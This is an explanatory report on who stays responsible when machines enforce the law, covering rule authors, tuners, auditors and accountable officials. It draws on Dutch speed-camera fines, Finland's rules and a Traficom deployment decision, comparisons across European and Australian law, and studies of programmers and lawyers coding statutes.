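# What people remain responsible for when machines enforce the law: writing the rules, setting the parameters, auditing the results and answering for errors

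## How machines enforce rules and which jobs stay with people

Automated enforcement is the use of a machine to do some or all of the work of finding a breach of a rule, deciding the case and issuing the sanction or refusal. Speed cameras are the familiar example. Tax offices and benefit agencies work in much the same way on a larger scale. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people filed each year in the Netherlands. Officials handled the rest, which the software had flagged as possible fraud.

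When machines enforce the law, people still write the rules, choose the settings, check the results, hear complaints and answer for what goes wrong. The easiest way to see why these jobs remain, while others have disappeared, is to follow one case from start to finish.

### One speeding case, from sensor to fine

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. Surveillance covers everything up to the finding that somebody may have broken the law. Analysis identifies the person and decides guilt and penalty, and action carries out the penalty. An agency can automate one stage without automating the others. For example, a police officer with a speed gun has automated only part of surveillance.

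Dutch speeding fines make a good test case because the country changed systems in 1990, and *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the procedure before and after the change.

Catching a speeding driver used to require an officer in a patrol car to be on that road, notice the driver and decide the car was worth stopping. Since 1990, cameras have done most of this work, photographing the number plate of any car that passes above a set speed. Enforcement now depends on where the camera is and what speed triggers it, both of which people chose. Red-light cameras have a similar setting, often a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes.

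Under the old procedure, several people could be involved at the analysis stage. The officer talked to the driver and judged whether a warning would be enough. If the driver got a ticket and did not pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the case and could propose a higher amount, lower it or drop the matter. The next step was a court. Any of these people could ask why the driver had been speeding, whether it was a first offence and whether anyone had been in danger. Under the new procedure, as it stood in 2002, police clerks entered the camera's data, and computers at a central collection agency, known by its Dutch initials CJIB, turned the data into fines. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit cost a fixed sum whatever the circumstances. The new law also took away the chance of a reduction from the prosecutor for drivers who could prove that a traffic sign was missing.

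The way fines are issued and collected changed too. The officer used to write the ticket, and the police were supposed to collect any fine the court later imposed, but usually not much happened if the driver still refused to pay. The CJIB's system now sends the fine and follows up on payment automatically. A person first considers the case when a driver appeals to the prosecutor, which few drivers did.

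Automation replaced only some of the officer's judgements. A trigger value replaced the officer's visual judgement, and a schedule of fixed fines replaced the prosecutor's judgement of the right amount, but no one considered why the driver was speeding any more. The legislature had moved these offences from criminal law, which required an individual assessment, to administrative law, which did not.

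### Written rules, learned models and human signatures

The Dutch fine follows a rule that people wrote, which sets the amount by how far the measured speed is above the limit. Other systems apply a statistical model that a computer has derived from past examples. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, explains that experts supply the knowledge in the older kind of system, while in machine learning developers give the computer a task and many examples, and it finds which features go together with the outcome of interest. A tax office could train a model on old returns that its inspectors had marked as fraudulent or honest, then use it to give every new return a risk score.

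The difference between written rules and learned models matters to anyone who has to explain or correct a decision. With a written rule, a lawyer can in principle compare the code with the statute and find the line that departs from it. A learned model has no such line, so the first places to look for a fault are the examples people chose to train it on and the outcome they chose for it to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applicants based on its staff's earlier admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so.

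In practice, the rules in a written-rule system can be hard to isolate. Zouridis and colleagues looked at two such Dutch systems, for income tax and child benefit, and found them so old and so often patched that even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules. Many systems also combine written rules with learned models. A camera system, for example, may use a learned model to read the number plate and then look up the fine in a fixed table.

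Enforcement systems also differ in whether a person reviews each case. The Dutch fine is a fully automated decision, meaning that it takes effect without anyone having considered the case. In England, National Highways, the government company that runs the motorways, supplies the cameras and sends their evidence to the police, who examine it before deciding whether to prosecute, according to the government's guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* (2025).

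The value of the English arrangement depends on what the person does before signing. Bovens and Zouridis describe the Dutch student grants office of the early 1980s, where officials were formally responsible for assessing each application but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's answer. This is usually called rubber-stamping, which means approving the machine's output without an examination that could have changed the result.

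### Where the discretion went

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between outcomes that the law allows. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who deal directly with the public, in effect make policy, because their choices determine who gets a benefit or a fine. Bovens and Zouridis argue that computers have moved this power to other people.

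Bovens and Zouridis describe a move through three kinds of agency. In a street-level agency, a case officer decides and the computer stores the file. In a screen-level agency, an official enters the case into a program that makes most of the decision. In a system-level agency, nobody handles routine cases, and the most important staff are the system's designers, who never meet a driver or a student. Designers make choices about the law when they settle what a vague word in the statute means, which definition to use and which other agency's data to connect. The designers of the student grants system, for instance, had to turn the provisions on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading.

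Bovens and Zouridis confined their thesis to large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under detailed legislation, and they based it on two Dutch examples. Not all later research supports it. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that staff in such agencies kept some freedom of interpretation and that the computer system merely concealed it. The thesis still looks largely right for camera fines, because the CJIB's staff entered data, verified addresses and dealt with payments that the computer could not process, and these tasks leave little to interpret.

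By 2020 the designers had gained influence. The CJIB had put a small group of software developers in a building within walking distance of the main organisation and left them free to think up new applications. But a minister or senior manager still held formal authority and had to approve each change. An account of responsibility therefore needs to cover both the developers who shape the system and the officials who can reject their changes.

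### The jobs that remain

Bovens and Zouridis expected three groups of staff to remain in a system-level agency: designers and their legal specialists, managers, and the people who deal with the public, including the lawyers who handle objections. With some adjustment, their list gives five jobs for people.

| Role | Task | In the speed-camera case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | Turns a legal provision into the rule the machine applies; the term includes the lawyers and officials who approve the code | Writes the rule linking a measured speed and the limit in force to a fine |
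| Tuner | Sets the adjustable values, such as thresholds, tolerances and penalty schedules | Picks the margin above the limit at which the camera triggers |
| Auditor | Checks the system's decisions, or its human reviewers, against evidence the system did not produce | Compares the camera's record with a separate log of what the signs displayed |
| Responsible official | Answers in law, by name, for putting the procedure into use and keeping it in use | Approves the cameras and can order them off |
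| Handler of objections | Re-examines a case when the person affected disputes it | Considers a driver's evidence that the sign had only just changed |

The roles of author and tuner both derive from the design group. They need separate names because a rule and its settings change at different times and are often changed by different people. A lawyer may approve the code once, for example, while somebody else adjusts a tolerance every year. The role of responsible official derives from the managers' formal authority, and the extent of that official's legal liability varies by country.

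The original staff list does not include an auditor. This omission matters because, as Zouridis and colleagues report, managers in these agencies check production only "in the quantitative sense", so they know how many decisions went out but not whether they were right. Bovens and Zouridis wanted outsiders, perhaps a national audit office, to check the decisions. There is good reason to keep auditing separate from writing the rules, because someone who misread the statute when writing a rule will probably misread it again when testing that rule.

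### Measuring the errors

An automated system can make two kinds of error. In a wrongful sanction, or false positive, the system penalises or refuses a person although the law, properly applied, did not call for it. In a missed violation, or false negative, it lets a real breach pass. Drivers complain about wrongful sanctions, but hardly anyone complains about having escaped a fine, so an agency that learns of its errors through objections will almost never hear about missed violations.

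Precision is the share of sanctions that are correct. If a camera system issues 1,000 fines and 970 of them are correct, its precision is 97%. The base rate is the share of all cases that involve a breach, here the share of passing drivers who are speeding.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. An imaginary, very inaccurate camera catches 95% of speeders and wrongly flags 1% of the drivers who keep to the limit. If 100,000 cars pass it on a road where 10% of drivers speed, it flags 9,500 of the 10,000 speeders and 900 of the 90,000 others, so about 91% of its fines are correct. On a road where 1% speed, the same camera flags 950 speeders and 990 innocent drivers, and precision falls to 49%. The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare, such as fraud in tax returns, so an accuracy figure from one setting is a poor guide to another.

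### Why one mistake in a rule repeats

Suppose 200 officers handle 50 cases each, and one of them misunderstands a provision that matters in a tenth of cases. That officer gets about 5 of the 10,000 cases wrong. If code with the same misunderstanding decides all 10,000, it gets 1,000 wrong. Hartzog and colleagues point out that automated systems react to the same input in the same way every time. They count this among the reasons for deliberately keeping some human inefficiency in the process, but it is also what makes a program consistent.

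In *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, Morse (2019) describes this as centralisation, meaning that one act, such as writing code, produces legal decisions for many people at once. Her example is timekeeping software that unlawfully leaves out breaks that employees work through. If 10 million workers each lost $1,000 a year, their combined loss would be $10 billion a year.

Some speed cameras in England enforce variable limits, which electronic signs raise and lower with the traffic, and the cameras and signs were sometimes slightly out of sync. Drivers had too little time to react to a new limit, or the camera recorded them as speeding when the limit had already changed. The minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in a written statement, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* (2025), that there had been about 2,650 false activations since 2021, out of roughly 6 million on the affected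 cameras. That is 0.04%, and not all of them led to a penalty. Although the rate was low, all the false activations came from a single timing fault, which dated from a camera upgrade that began in 2019.

Police examined the evidence but did not find the fault. An officer comparing a recorded speed with the limit recorded by the same equipment would have had no independent sign that the timing was off. In November 2026 the Home Office revoked its approval of the camera model, which in effect made it unusable for catching speeding drivers, as Jervis (2026) reports in *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*. In Ireland, defects in two fixed cameras invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences, according to *C&AG*, Cunningham's (2026) article on the state auditor's findings.

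People can also share a mistake without any software. Dutch grants officials used to give women students less money than men because women could supposedly sew their own clothes, and this idea became an informal rule. An individual official could still have ignored it, but no official has that chance when a program makes the decisions.

When a machine repeats an error, a single correction can reach every case. Morse bases her argument for enforcement action against software makers partly on this. But somebody has to find the fault first. National Highways reported the English fault to the government in September 2025, after someone challenged a single speeding offence on the M5. An official review later identified ten missed opportunities to bring the problem under control, according to press coverage discussed in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026).

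## Deciding whether a rule may be enforced without human review

Before a machine penalises people without human review, someone has to decide that it may, and agencies have often neglected to make that decision. Finland's tax administration and its social insurance institution, Kela, were already deciding cases by computer when a deputy parliamentary ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice found that their procedures lacked the necessary legal basis. Parliament's Administration Committee noted those findings in its report on the bill that followed, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*. The resulting rules, in force since 1 May 2023, are unusually explicit about who has to decide what, so Finland is the main example here.

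An agency can take the decision in five steps.

1. Find the legal basis. There must be a provision that allows a machine to issue this kind of decision, as well as the one that creates the fine.
2. Take the rule apart, condition by condition. A condition is determinate if a measurement or a register entry settles it, such as whether a car was registered on a given day. It needs judgement if two careful officials could reasonably disagree, such as whether a driver had a good excuse.
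3. Send every case that turns on judgement to a person, and write down how the system will recognise such a case.
4. Name the responsible official, the people who will check the system before launch and the people who will watch it afterwards.
5. Sign and publish a deployment decision, which is a formal decision to start using the procedure that states its scope, its conditions and who is responsible. Make a new one when a change in the law or the system reopens the earlier steps.

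If the agency finds no legal basis for enforcing a rule without human review, it cannot do so, however easy the rule would be to code. When one of the rule's conditions needs judgement, the agency can still automate the cases where that condition doesn't arise, provided the system can identify them.

### What a Finnish machine may decide

The Administrative Procedure Act, listed in the state's legal database, Finlex, as *434/2003* (2003), sets the conditions for automation. An authority may let a machine decide a case if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. Objections go to a person, with some exceptions in special legislation.

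The government's original bill had a looser test. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee pointed out that its wording could make an automated decision lawful simply because the authority had considered the matter in advance, whatever discretion the decision involved. The Administration Committee therefore proposed clearer wording, which requires that the case itself not call for individual consideration. The authority must still consider the matter beforehand, but doing so does not make it lawful to automate a discretionary question.

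The Legal Register Centre, a Finnish agency, handles requests for more time to pay a fine. According to its *Decisions on the use of automation*, a machine may decide only requests that meet every condition on a list. The applicant must be a private individual who applies online, gives a delivery address in Finland and asks for an extension of no more than a year. The penalty must be final or enforceable and must not expire during the extension. The applicant must have kept to any earlier payment decisions and must not have sent a second application that day. An employee decides all other requests.

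Almost everything on that list can be checked against a form or a register. The exception is the reason for the request, which has to be illness, unemployment or a poor financial situation. A machine can read which reason the applicant has given, but deciding whether somebody is poor enough to deserve more time takes judgement, so the condition is determinate only if the centre accepts the stated reason without checking it. That seems sensible for an extension of a few months, but it would be much less so if the machine were cancelling fines.

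The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) also distinguishes automated decisions from computer-drafted ones. The rules on automated decisions do not apply when its system prepares a draft and an officer verifies it, finalises it and makes the decision. An agency could abuse this distinction by approving drafts without properly reviewing them, so other laws include a test of whether the human involvement was meaningful.

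The law bars learning systems from making any final decision, though no provision mentions them. A machine decision must follow "processing rules", which the Information Management Act, as amended by *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), defines as rules that a natural person has written in advance. The Administration Committee noted that this excludes learning AI in practice, since nobody writes the rules that such a system derives from its examples. Officials may still use AI to help prepare a case as long as it does not make the final decision. For example, a tax office could let a learned model pick out returns for an inspector, but not reject a deduction.

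Finland is now reviewing that exclusion. The government has promised in its programme to enable official decisions made with AI, and in December 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a study of the legal conditions with its decision *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025). An interim report is due by the end of 2026, and the project runs until the end of 2027. The ministry notes, however, that authorities had not yet reported many concrete needs for AI in decision-making.

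### Names, records and criminal liability

When a machine decides a case, the people who prepared and supervised the procedure have to answer for the decision, and it is less clear who they are than when an official decides. Most of the Finnish rules are about making those people identifiable.

The Information Management Act requires the authority to record how it has divided the tasks. The documents describing the processing rules must be clear enough to show that the rules are lawful. They must cover how discrimination is avoided, how cases are investigated, how the person affected is heard and how reasons are given. Each document is dated and names an approver, who has to check that its content is lawful and so helps shape the system.

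The authority must also name someone responsible for quality before launch and someone responsible for monitoring and errors afterwards. The same person could presumably hold both posts, but that would be unwise for the same reason that people should not audit rules they wrote. If an error could affect the content of decisions, the authority must act without delay and record the error, its effects and the correction. For at least five years after each decision, it must be able to show which version of the rules it applied and where a person took part. Without that record, an agency that discovers a fault cannot easily identify the people it has wronged.

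Finnish officials can be held criminally liable for what they do in office. The act extends this liability to the authority's other public employees when they carry out these tasks, except that a court cannot remove them from office. A comparison of Nordic and Baltic law published by the Nordic Council of Ministers describes Finland as far along in handling liability for automated decisions.

The rules are weaker on outside checks. The bill would have required authorities to test their procedures and a national board to evaluate deployment decisions. The Administration Committee removed both provisions because it concluded that the bill regulated too much detail and would burden authorities disproportionately. An authority must still verify that the procedure matches its documents, but it chooses how to do so. The authority therefore assesses its own rule, approves its own assessment and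 publishes the outcome.

The law also had to specify when a change requires a new deployment decision. An agency must make one if it changes how people are heard, given reasons or allowed to object, or if the law changes in a relevant way. The committee exempted minor and technical changes, such as annual index adjustments and corrections of technical errors. This is sensible for an index that a statute prescribes. A change to a speed camera's tolerance would be harder to classify, because it is technically tiny but may decide whether thousands of people are fined.

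Private bodies have the same duties when they perform a public administrative task. For example, the insurance company If published a deployment decision, *Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönottopäätös* (2024), which covers motor liability insurance and its premiums and lists the company as the responsible authority.

### A real deployment decision: the €1,000 surcharge

Finnish owners can register a car as removed from traffic use and stop paying vehicle tax on it. If somebody drives the car anyway, Traficom, the transport and communications agency, imposes a surcharge of five times the annual tax, with a minimum of €1,000. The surcharge would be €1,000 for a car taxed at €150 a year and €1,500 for one taxed at €300. Traficom can also add €10 in back tax.

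Traficom's *Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönottopäätös*, which a head of department and an expert signed on 23 October 2024, allows a machine to run this procedure from opening the case to sending the bill. It works as follows:

- The police, customs or the border guard come across the car in traffic and send Traficom an electronic report. If the report arrives in another form, an employee enters it into the automatic procedure, provided it meets the conditions.
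- The tax system checks that the register showed the car as removed from traffic use at that moment. If the car is not in the register at all, an official takes over.
- The system opens a case and sends a request for an explanation.
- It then waits for a set period. If nobody replies and no relevant register entry changes, it imposes the surcharge on the person whom the register shows as liable.
- If a reply arrives, the case leaves the automatic procedure and an official decides it. An official also handles any later objection.

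A person therefore still detects the breach. Automation begins only after an officer has encountered the car on the road, so the procedure has less risk of a sensor fault than a speed camera.

The condition that is difficult to check is who has to pay. Under the Vehicle Tax Act this is normally the registered owner or holder, whom a computer can look up. But if somebody used the car without the owner's or holder's consent, the user is liable, and no register records consent. Traficom deals with this by asking, and an official takes over the case if there is any reply, so the software never has to assess whether a reply contains an excuse or whether the excuse is good enough.

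This is a good way to route cases, and other agencies could copy it, but it assumes that people who don't reply have nothing to explain. That is probably right for most recipients. It is less safe for someone who has moved house, is in hospital or cannot follow an official letter, and €1,000 may be a serious sum for these same people. An agency using this design should at least find out what share of the people who don't reply later object successfully. If that share is much higher than among people who do reply, the letters are failing to get replies from people who have something to explain.

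The published decision shows the scope of the procedure and how cases are routed, which is more than most countries disclose. It has much less information on whether the procedure works. Traficom states that the process meets the legal requirements and that the agency has documented and tested it carefully, and lists the three sets of documents behind that conclusion, which cover the processing rules, quality control and the division of tasks. The decision does not include test results, the number of cases or the length of the waiting period, and nobody can appeal against it.

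The machine had also been imposing the surcharge since May 2017. The law gave existing systems 18 months to comply, until the start of November 2024, and Traficom signed its decision about a week before the deadline. It signed a similar decision for driving theory tests, *Automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönottopäätös* (2024), on 31 October, nearly nine years after automating them. If's decision has the same date. Saying no at that stage would have meant switching off a working system and finding staff to do its work. These decisions are therefore weak evidence of how strict the Finnish test is, and decisions on new systems will be better evidence.

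### What other countries permit

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency issuing fines will usually need the exception for authorised decisions, because people do not consent to fines and have no contract with the agency. Finland based its legislation on this exception. A separate directive covers police and prosecutors when they deal with crime, so an agency first has to establish whether its penalty is criminal or administrative.

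The European Commission wants to rewrite Article 22 in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be structured as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states seemed to drop the idea, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article applies for now.

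Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means a choice of what to do once the conditions are met, such as whether to impose a penalty at all. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether a condition is met, and courts review that judgment only to a limited extent. German law is stricter than Finnish law in requiring a separate provision that covers the type of decision. The Finnish act gives a general permission that an agency activates with its deployment decision.

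A lawyer can apply much of the German test by reading the statute, without seeing the system. But some conditions that pass the test are hard to code. A vague term such as "reliable" may leave the authority no margin of assessment, because a court will decide for itself what the word means, but applying it to a particular person can still take considerable thought. That case would fail the Finnish test, which excludes matters that need individual consideration. An agency designing its own procedure would benefit from applying both tests.

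In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, upheld a law allowing administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm, but attached conditions. The authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in their case. The Council therefore concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

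The French limit excludes fewer systems than the Finnish one. A model that developers train once and then freeze does not revise its own rules, so the wording of the French limit could allow it if the authority can explain it. The Finnish limit would exclude it because no person wrote its rules. For anyone who has to defend a decision afterwards, the French requirement to explain seems more useful than the Finnish requirement that people write the rules, since people can write rules that nobody can understand. Even IT experts could not isolate the rules in the old Dutch tax and child benefit systems. Those systems would satisfy a ban on learning systems, but the agency would still be unable to explain its decisions.

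The United Kingdom has instead loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Significant decisions that use other data are no longer generally prohibited, but Article 22C requires safeguards, including information, a chance to make representations and human intervention on request. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement and on the safeguards. A public body still needs legal power to issue a penalty, but data protection law no longer requires specific authorisation to automate such a decision fully.

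| Country | What permits full automation | What must go to a person | Learning systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | A general statute plus a deployment decision by the agency | Anything that needs case-by-case consideration, and nearly all objections | Excluded, because a person must write the rules |
| Germany, section 35a | A separate provision for the type of decision | Decisions with discretion or a margin of assessment | No express exclusion |
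| France | A general statute, with the Constitutional Council's conditions | Administrative appeals, which an algorithm may not decide alone | Excluded as the sole basis if they can revise their rules unchecked |
| United Kingdom | No specific authorisation needed unless the data are especially sensitive | Cases in which the person asks for human intervention | No express exclusion |

Australia has so far authorised automated decisions one statute at a time. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which the law then treats as the head's own. This provision establishes who made a decision but not which decisions are fit for a computer. After Robodebt, the unlawful automated welfare-debt scheme, a royal commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework,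 with a clear route to review, plain-language notice and business rules open to independent experts. The government put forward a plan in July 2026, and a private member's bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, followed in September. The plan does not change any agency's powers, and the bill will not unless both houses pass it, which seldom happens to a private member's bill without government support. Until Parliament legislates, an Australian agency has to look for permission in the act it administers.

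New Zealand still has no overarching law or standards on how agencies should use automated decisions. Its Law Commission (2026) announced in April that the Minister of Justice had asked it to review the legal issues.

### Whether to remove the human at all

All these rules assume that some cases are safe to decide without a person. Hartzog and colleagues are wary of that assumption, even for simple rules. They argue that legislatures wrote many laws expecting officers to miss most breaches and forgive some of the rest, so perfect enforcement makes those laws harsher. They want an agency that automates one stage of enforcement to preserve human inefficiency at another.

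Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a driver speeds slightly on 200 trips a year, the fine is €100, and a patrol catches one such trip in 500. The driver pays about €40 a year on average. With cameras that catch every trip, the same habit costs €20,000 a year, which no legislator who voted for a €100 fine had in mind.

The argument for human inefficiency is more convincing as a warning about penalties than as a reason to have a person review each case. If perfect detection makes a fine too harsh, the legislature can lower the fine, or the agency can set a tolerance or cap the number of fines in a month. Those changes treat every driver alike. An official who lets some drivers off also reduces the total, but the relief then depends on which official a driver gets. The argument is stronger for circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, such as a driver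 rushing an injured passenger to hospital. A person can recognise those if the procedure gives that person the chance to hear about them.

How human officers use their discretion is partly an empirical question, but it has been hard to study in traffic policing. Police records include the drivers whom officers stopped but omit those who drove just as fast and were ignored. A higher rate of tickets for one group might mean that officers treat it worse or that its members drive faster. In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal, Brandon and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using location data from more than 200,000 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. The data included drivers' speeds whether or not the police stopped them, so the researchers could compare drivers travelling at the same speed.

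The researchers found that drivers from racial or ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers traveling at the same speeds, and paid 23% to 34% more in fines. They found no evidence that differences in accident or reoffending rates explained the gap.

This is good evidence that human discretion is not simply mercy. But it comes from one state and one kind of driver, and it concerns officers on the road choosing whom to stop and what to charge. An official who reads a written explanation at a desk has a different task and information, and may behave better or worse. The study therefore supports automating detection more strongly than removing the official at Traficom who reads the replies. Cameras alone also don't end unequal treatment, since people choose which neighbourhoods get them.

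In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to a human decision when the state uses machine learning. He considers four possible grounds for such a right and finds that none justifies it: that people decide more accurately, that those affected have an interest in taking part and being given reasons, that machine decisions lack proper individual reasoning, and that machine decisions harm others. In most cases, he argues, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, enforceable in court, would serve people better.

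A risk score is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Among tax returns scored as 80% likely to be fraudulent, about 80% should be fraudulent, and the same should hold within different groups of taxpayers. Huq's proposal has the merit of requiring something measurable, whereas an official could satisfy a right to a human decision by approving the machine's output without considering it. But calibration is a property of many decisions taken together. If an agency penalised everyone in that 80% group, about one in five would be innocent even if the model were perfectly calibrated, and they could not tell from their own letters whether it was. The right would give little protection without auditors who can obtain the data and a way for innocent people to raise facts that the model never had.

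So the main choice is where in the process to put people. For a determinate rule, an official who re-reads the same register entry adds almost nothing, and the Lyft findings give reason to worry if that official can also waive the penalty. An official is much more useful where new information comes in, as in Traficom's replies.

Under rules in force since January 2024, a machine at Finnish Customs may grant certain requests to review a decision, but a customs official must issue any refusal. An enforcement agency could similarly let a machine drop weak cases but require a person to confirm each penalty. This would protect people from unreviewed penalties but take more staff time. The agency would also have to check a sample of the dropped cases itself, since objections would not reveal how many real breaches it was letting go.

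## Writing the rule as code and keeping it true to the law

A speed limit is about as precise as a legal rule can be, so Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti used one to test what happens when programmers turn law into software. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the readings to 52 programmers. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* recounts that the results from the same data ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

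The researchers presented the work in 2013 as *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task. One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent, which leaves room to forgive small excesses. A third group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The specification reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

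Part of the range must reflect these instructions, since a program that forgives small excesses issues fewer tickets. But an agency's programmers face the same choice between the letter of the law and its intent, often without anyone telling them which to follow. When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The other student said yes, provided she could build in an exemption for herself.

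### How one stretch of speeding becomes 350 offences

In an invented example, the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, the fine is €100, and a sensor records the car's speed once a second. A driver goes slightly too fast for 140 seconds, slows to 49 for 5 seconds behind a turning car, speeds for another 100 seconds, slows again for 5 seconds, and speeds for a final 110. The sensor has taken 350 readings above the limit.

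| What the code counts as one offence | Offences | Total fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each reading above the limit | 350 | €35,000 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above the limit | 3 | €300 |
| Each run, but runs less than 30 seconds apart count together | 1 | €100 |

Counting every reading is a literal way to apply a law against driving faster than the limit, but it makes the penalty depend on the equipment. If the agency buys a sensor that takes ten readings a second, the same drive produces 3,500 offences, although the law hasn't changed. Counting unbroken runs is more sensible, but a driver who hovers around 50 could collect dozens of fines in a few minutes. The last version gives the result most people would expect, but it relies on a 30-second gap that the programmer made up.

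A lawyer would recognise this as a question of when continuing conduct amounts to a single offence and would look for an answer in the statute and case law, but a programmer might not realise there was a legal question. Nobody needed to settle it before machines counted the offences, because an officer who stopped this driver would normally have written one ticket.

### A procedure for the author

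Writing legal rules in a form that computers can execute is usually called "rules as code". Some of its supporters want legislatures to draft the text and the code of a new law together, so that problems in one can lead to changes in the other. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, places this on a range of practices from adding searchable labels to statutes to enacting code as the law itself. Most enforcement agencies, however, have an existing statute and need a program that follows it.

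The rule's author can work through six steps.

1. Link each line or block of code to the provision it implements. If there is no provision to link to, label the line as an assumption.
2. Record every interpretive choice, with the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the name of the person who approved it.
3. Have a lawyer and a programmer write the rule together.
4. Test the code against decided cases, whose answers came from someone other than the author.
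5. Publish the code, the record of choices and the tests.
6. Keep every version, marked with the dates of the events it governs, and make somebody responsible for watching for changes in the law.

For the speeding driver, the agency could note in the step 2 record that the act does not settle whether a brief drop below the limit ends an offence. It would list the three ways of counting, explain why it merged runs less than 30 seconds apart, and name the head of the legal department as the approver. If a court later rejects that reading, the agency can find and change the line of code and identify everyone whose fine depended on it. Without the record, someone would have to work out from the code that there had been a choice.

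The approver needs authority over the rule as well as technical knowledge. Robohub reports that the researchers who ran the speeding experiment warned against outsourcing the coding of law to third parties, because details that look minor can change the result so much that someone with rule-making authority should decide them. An agency can still hire contractors to write software, but it should not let them settle questions of law by default.

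When an agency publishes code under its own name, outsiders can find mistakes, but claimants, employers and perhaps the agency's own staff may stop reading the statute. Diver gives the example of a benefits calculator whose output people treat as legally accurate even when it isn't. The agency should therefore state next to the code that the enacted text prevails, and officials who handle objections should start from that text.

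Diver's deeper objection is that legal rules get their meaning when people interpret and argue about them in a particular context, while code takes effect without anyone interpreting it at that moment. This seems right, and it is a strong argument against enacting code as law. It has less force against coding a narrow rule that the legislature has already made determinate, as long as a person who disagrees with the coded reading can get someone to reconsider it. But the speeding example shows that even a narrow rule requires more interpretation than it appears to.

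### Lawyers diverge as well

The West Point students had no legal training. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested whether three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on a coding project, would code a statute more consistently. In the first week, each assistant separately coded four fair dealing provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, which allow people to use protected work for purposes such as research or news reporting. They used a language that represents obligations, permissions and exceptions directly.

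The researchers compared the "atoms", the basic true-or-false statements that the rules are built from, such as "the work is a computer program". On average, pairs of coders shared about 4% of their atoms, and they had no rules in common.

Before the second week, the coders met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately coded three other provisions. The meeting made their vocabulary much more consistent but hardly helped with the rules. This time they shared about 58% of their atoms but only 1% of their rules.

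These figures overstate the legal disagreement because they compare how the coders wrote the rules, not what the rules would decide. One coder put "research or study" into a single atom, while another split the same provision into eight. To exclude computer programs, one coder put a "not" inside the rule and another wrote a separate exception that overrode it, and both versions were valid. When the researchers tidied up spelling, tense and structure by hand, the similarity of the rules rose to about 17% for the first week and 39% for the second.

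Some members of the same research effort later tried a stricter method. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes two groups of four law students in Dhaka who learned a fixed procedure for turning sentences into atoms and then into rules.

| Study and condition | Rules in common, as written | Rules in common, after researchers tidied or matched equivalent wording |
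| --- | --- | --- |
| Witt and colleagues, coding alone | 0% | 17% |
| Witt and colleagues, after agreeing key terms | 1% | 39% |
| Dhaka students, without monitoring | 18% | 38% |
| Dhaka students, with training and monitoring | 87% | 97% |

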